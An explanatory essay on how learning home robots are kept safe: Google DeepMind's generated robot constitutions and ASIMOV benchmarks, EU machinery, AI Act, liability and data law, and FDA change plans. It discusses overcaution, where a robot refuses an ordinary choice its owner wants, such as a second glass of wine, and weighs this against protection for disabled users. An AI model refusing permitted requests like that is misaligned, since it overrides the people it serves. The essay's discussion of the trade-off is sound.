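Numbers work for force and distance, but not for a rule like "don't serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy". Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, proposed writing such rules as a *robot constitution*, a list in ordinary language that goes at the start of an AI model's prompt. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, generated the rules from examples:

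1. A program takes a harmless picture of a home or office, and a vision-language model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator makes the change.
2. The vision-language model invents contexts for the picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each, and writes rules that would prevent the bad ones.
3. The program assembles these rules into constitutions of different lengths.
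4. An automatic process amends the rules, partly by imagining altered situations. This tends to make them more general.

The same act can be right or wrong depending on the context. Picking up a chainsaw may suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing the table.

The same process produced ASIMOV, a set of test questions that also draws on hospital injury reports. Each question gives a model a situation and an instruction, and the model classifies the instruction as undesirable or not. With the best generated constitution, its answers matched people's judgements 84.3 percent of the time, better than with no constitution or with human-written rules. Amending one generated constitution raised its score from 68.7 to 80.6 percent.

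A score of 84.3 percent still means about one wrong judgement in six. That would be unacceptable for a force limit, so a constitution can add to physical limits but can't replace them. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a constitution made up of a few general principles depends on the underlying model already being aligned, and they found that long, prescriptive constitutions held up better when the model was compromised.

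Later versions of the benchmark test more than judgement. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues) presents ASIMOV-2.0, which covers physical common sense, such as not handing hot coffee to a child. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the model that plans a robot's work refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

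Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the planning model also halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that its detection of people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system, and compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes.

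### When a limit takes away a choice

ASIMOV measures "desirability", which Sermanet and colleagues chose because it includes preferences as well as injuries. They acknowledge that desirability varies between individuals, and they had people vote to decide the labels. A robot that scores well may therefore refuse something that most people would dislike but its owner wants.

This matters most to people who can't do the task themselves. If a robot refuses to bring Paul a second glass of wine, he can pour it himself, but if he were paralysed, the manufacturer's rule would decide what he drinks. Disability advocates call the right to take ordinary chances the *dignity of risk*, a phrase Robert Perske popularised in 1972.

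A physical limit can have the same effect. In the early 2010s, Henry Evans, who had lost his speech and nearly all movement after a stroke, used a research robot called PR2 to shave his face. A rule that tools must stay 30 centimetres from a person's head would have made this impossible, and would also stop a robot from feeding someone with a spoon.

But a person who can't push a robot away depends especially on its limits. A sensible compromise is to separate risks to the user from risks to others. An adult could let the robot near their own face, at very low speed and force and with a stop control they can operate, but could not waive the limits that protect a visitor. Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend one universal constitution because rules need to fit different legal, cultural and administrative settings, and they value constitutions partly because people can read and change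 them. In a care home, somebody would still have to decide whether the resident or the staff may change the rules.

### What European law requires

The main European law on this question is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Chambers legal guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). The regulation comes close to the design described above. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Paul would count as an operator, because the term covers anyone who operates or adjusts the machine.

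For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", the Regulation adds that

- the machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space"
- it must be able to record how its safety software makes decisions, and the data must remain available for a year
- people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.

The rules leave some room for disabled users' choices. A manufacturer may build in several operating modes with different protective measures, and may reserve some functions for certain categories of operator. It could therefore design and test a personal-care mode in advance, but the user couldn't create one by teaching the robot.

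Intertek (2025), a certification company, points out that the Regulation never explicitly defines self-evolving behaviour, and argues that the term covers more than many technologists would assume. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, finds the "defined task and movement space" problematic because users often decide what a robot does and where, and these decisions change from day to day. If Paul teaches his robot to water the plants on the balcony, it's unclear whether he has stayed within its defined space or enlarged it. Mahler expects technical standards to settle such questions.

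It's also uncertain whether the Regulation covers home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, but it doesn't define "household appliance". A robot vacuum probably is one, and a humanoid that folds laundry and carries coffee might be. The EU's general product safety law would still apply to risks that no specific law covers. It requires assessors to consider a product's learning functions, but it has no detailed rules like those above.

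### The AI Act and the missing standards

The EU's AI Act was going to add its own requirements for high-risk AI in machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the wait a "two-year limbo" and argues that technical standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says the protection was moved, not dropped. The wait comes less from the move than from the same law's postponement of the AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products, from August 2027 to August 2028. Machinery would have waited until then even without the move. In the meantime, the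 law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to avoid liability by basing their risk assessments on current technical standards and taking account of the state of science and technology.

The new law also narrows what counts as a safety component. It excludes AI used only for convenience, unless its failure would endanger people or property. A program that learns how Ines likes her shirts folded therefore isn't a safety component, but one that learns how far to keep boiling water from her might be, if nothing else stops the robot when the program is wrong.

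Who checks the robot depends on a similar distinction. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the products that need an outside assessment include safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. Manufacturers can assess most other machinery themselves. A company can thus avoid this outside check by keeping learning out of its robot's safety functions. That is usually the safer design too, but it means no outsider has to examine what the robot may learn within its limits.

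Standards are meant to supply the detail, but those for home robots are unfinished. ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, dates from 2014. In June 2026, its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. The draft covers personal and commercial service robots and sets requirements for physical contact with people.

Humanoids need their own rules because cutting the power, which stops an arm on a table, can make a humanoid fall on whoever pressed the button. The engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a fixed or naturally stable machine. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* will cover robots that balance actively, but only in industrial settings, and it was still at the committee stage in June 2026. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*,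 a talk for the standards body ASTM, Prather lists "untrained user interaction" among the risks that existing standards overlook, and nearly everyone who teaches a robot at home will be untrained.

### Approving changes in advance

A safety test normally covers the product as sold, but a robot that learns may behave differently a month later. The European Union therefore requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards it can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve. Anyone who later changes the machine in a way the manufacturer didn't plan may have to get it reassessed if the change creates enough new danger to require significant new protective measures. This could affect a company that sells extra skills for another firm's robot. Paul's lessons shouldn't count as such a change if the manufacturer planned for them.

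The United States has stricter rules for robots with a medical purpose. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classes powered leg exoskeletons for medical use as Class II devices, available on prescription. Manufacturers must validate the software, analyse the risks and evaluate the device clinically. PREC's few shared policies are meant to reduce the need to repeat this work for every wearer's own policy.

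Manufacturers can also reduce the burden by submitting a *predetermined change control plan* to the FDA when they first apply for approval. The plan describes what may change later, how the company will develop and test each change, and what benefits and risks the changes bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. FDA guidance from December 2024 allows for automatic changes and for changes that differ from one patient to another, so a plan could in principle cover a device that its wearer teaches.

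Suppose a company wants wearers to teach an exoskeleton when in the stride to push. It might let them shift the timing by up to 10 percent of a stride in either direction, test the device at both limits, and have it return to the original setting if the wearer becomes less stable. The preferred timings in Schäfer and colleagues' study spanned slightly more than this range, so it might not suit everyone. More adjustable settings also require many more tests. With six, trying every combination of highest and lowest values takes 2⁶ = 64 tests, and the most dangerous combination may involve values between those limits.

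A plan like this suits preferences that can be set as numbers within a range. It's much harder to write one for a humanoid that accepts any spoken instruction, because nobody can list the changes in advance. A household robot without a medical purpose doesn't need FDA approval. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall if such a robot proves dangerous, but it doesn't normally approve products before sale.

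### Who pays when a taught behaviour hurts someone?

Suppose Paul teaches his robot to serve soup quickly, and it scalds a guest. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. The guest wouldn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. When deciding whether the robot was defective, a court must consider how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. The guest could argue that a safe robot would never have learned to move hot soup so fast.

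A manufacturer can often escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It can't do so if the defect comes from software it still controls, which will include the software on most robots that receive updates. Paul's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the guest, though Paul may also be liable under national law. If Paul scalds himself because he taught the robot badly, a court can reduce or refuse his compensation. The Directive would also cover his ruined laptop, unless he used it only for work.

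In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law. An injured person would typically argue that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate, and many states reduce the compensation of someone who was partly at fault. Courts in Europe and the United States have largely yet to decide how to divide blame between a manufacturer and an owner who taught the robot.

These rules give manufacturers a reason to restrict what people can teach their robots. The restrictions protect guests, but because a manufacturer would bear much of the cost of an accident, it is also less likely to offer the personal-care mode a disabled user might want.

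### Who may see the recordings?

To prove what the robot had learned, the guest would need its records. Mahler notes that the safety data required by the Machinery Regulation serve only to show an authority that the machine complies, if the authority makes a justified request. But other laws may force a company to disclose the data for other purposes. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order a manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence if the injured person has a plausible claim.

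Safety logs are a small part of what a robot records. Demonstrations and corrections can produce hours of video from inside a home, which a company may want to keep for training. Tau does this unless the customer asks for deletion. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. Mahler points out that the Machinery Regulation's one-year rule doesn't mention the GDPR's limit, so a manufacturer has to reconcile the two.

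The GDPR also gives people the right to see their data and, in many cases, to have it deleted. Guests have these rights too, but they may not know that the robot was recording. The EU's Data Act also gives owners a right to the data their connected products generate, but generally not to what a company infers from it. If Paul changed brands, he might be able to take his answers with him but not the reward function that his old robot learned from them.

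Even without video, preferences can reveal a person's health, as the remarks in Shankar and colleagues' study did. The GDPR treats health information as especially sensitive and usually requires explicit consent or another specific justification for using it. A robot could store its owner's weights on board and send nothing to the manufacturer, but then other customers couldn't benefit from what it learned.

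Deletion is easiest when each user's preferences are stored separately. Once a company has trained a shared model on Paul's recordings, erasing the files doesn't remove what the model learned from them. ISO is preparing a standard for humanoid training data, with requirements for quality, security and privacy, but it was still a working draft in April 2026.
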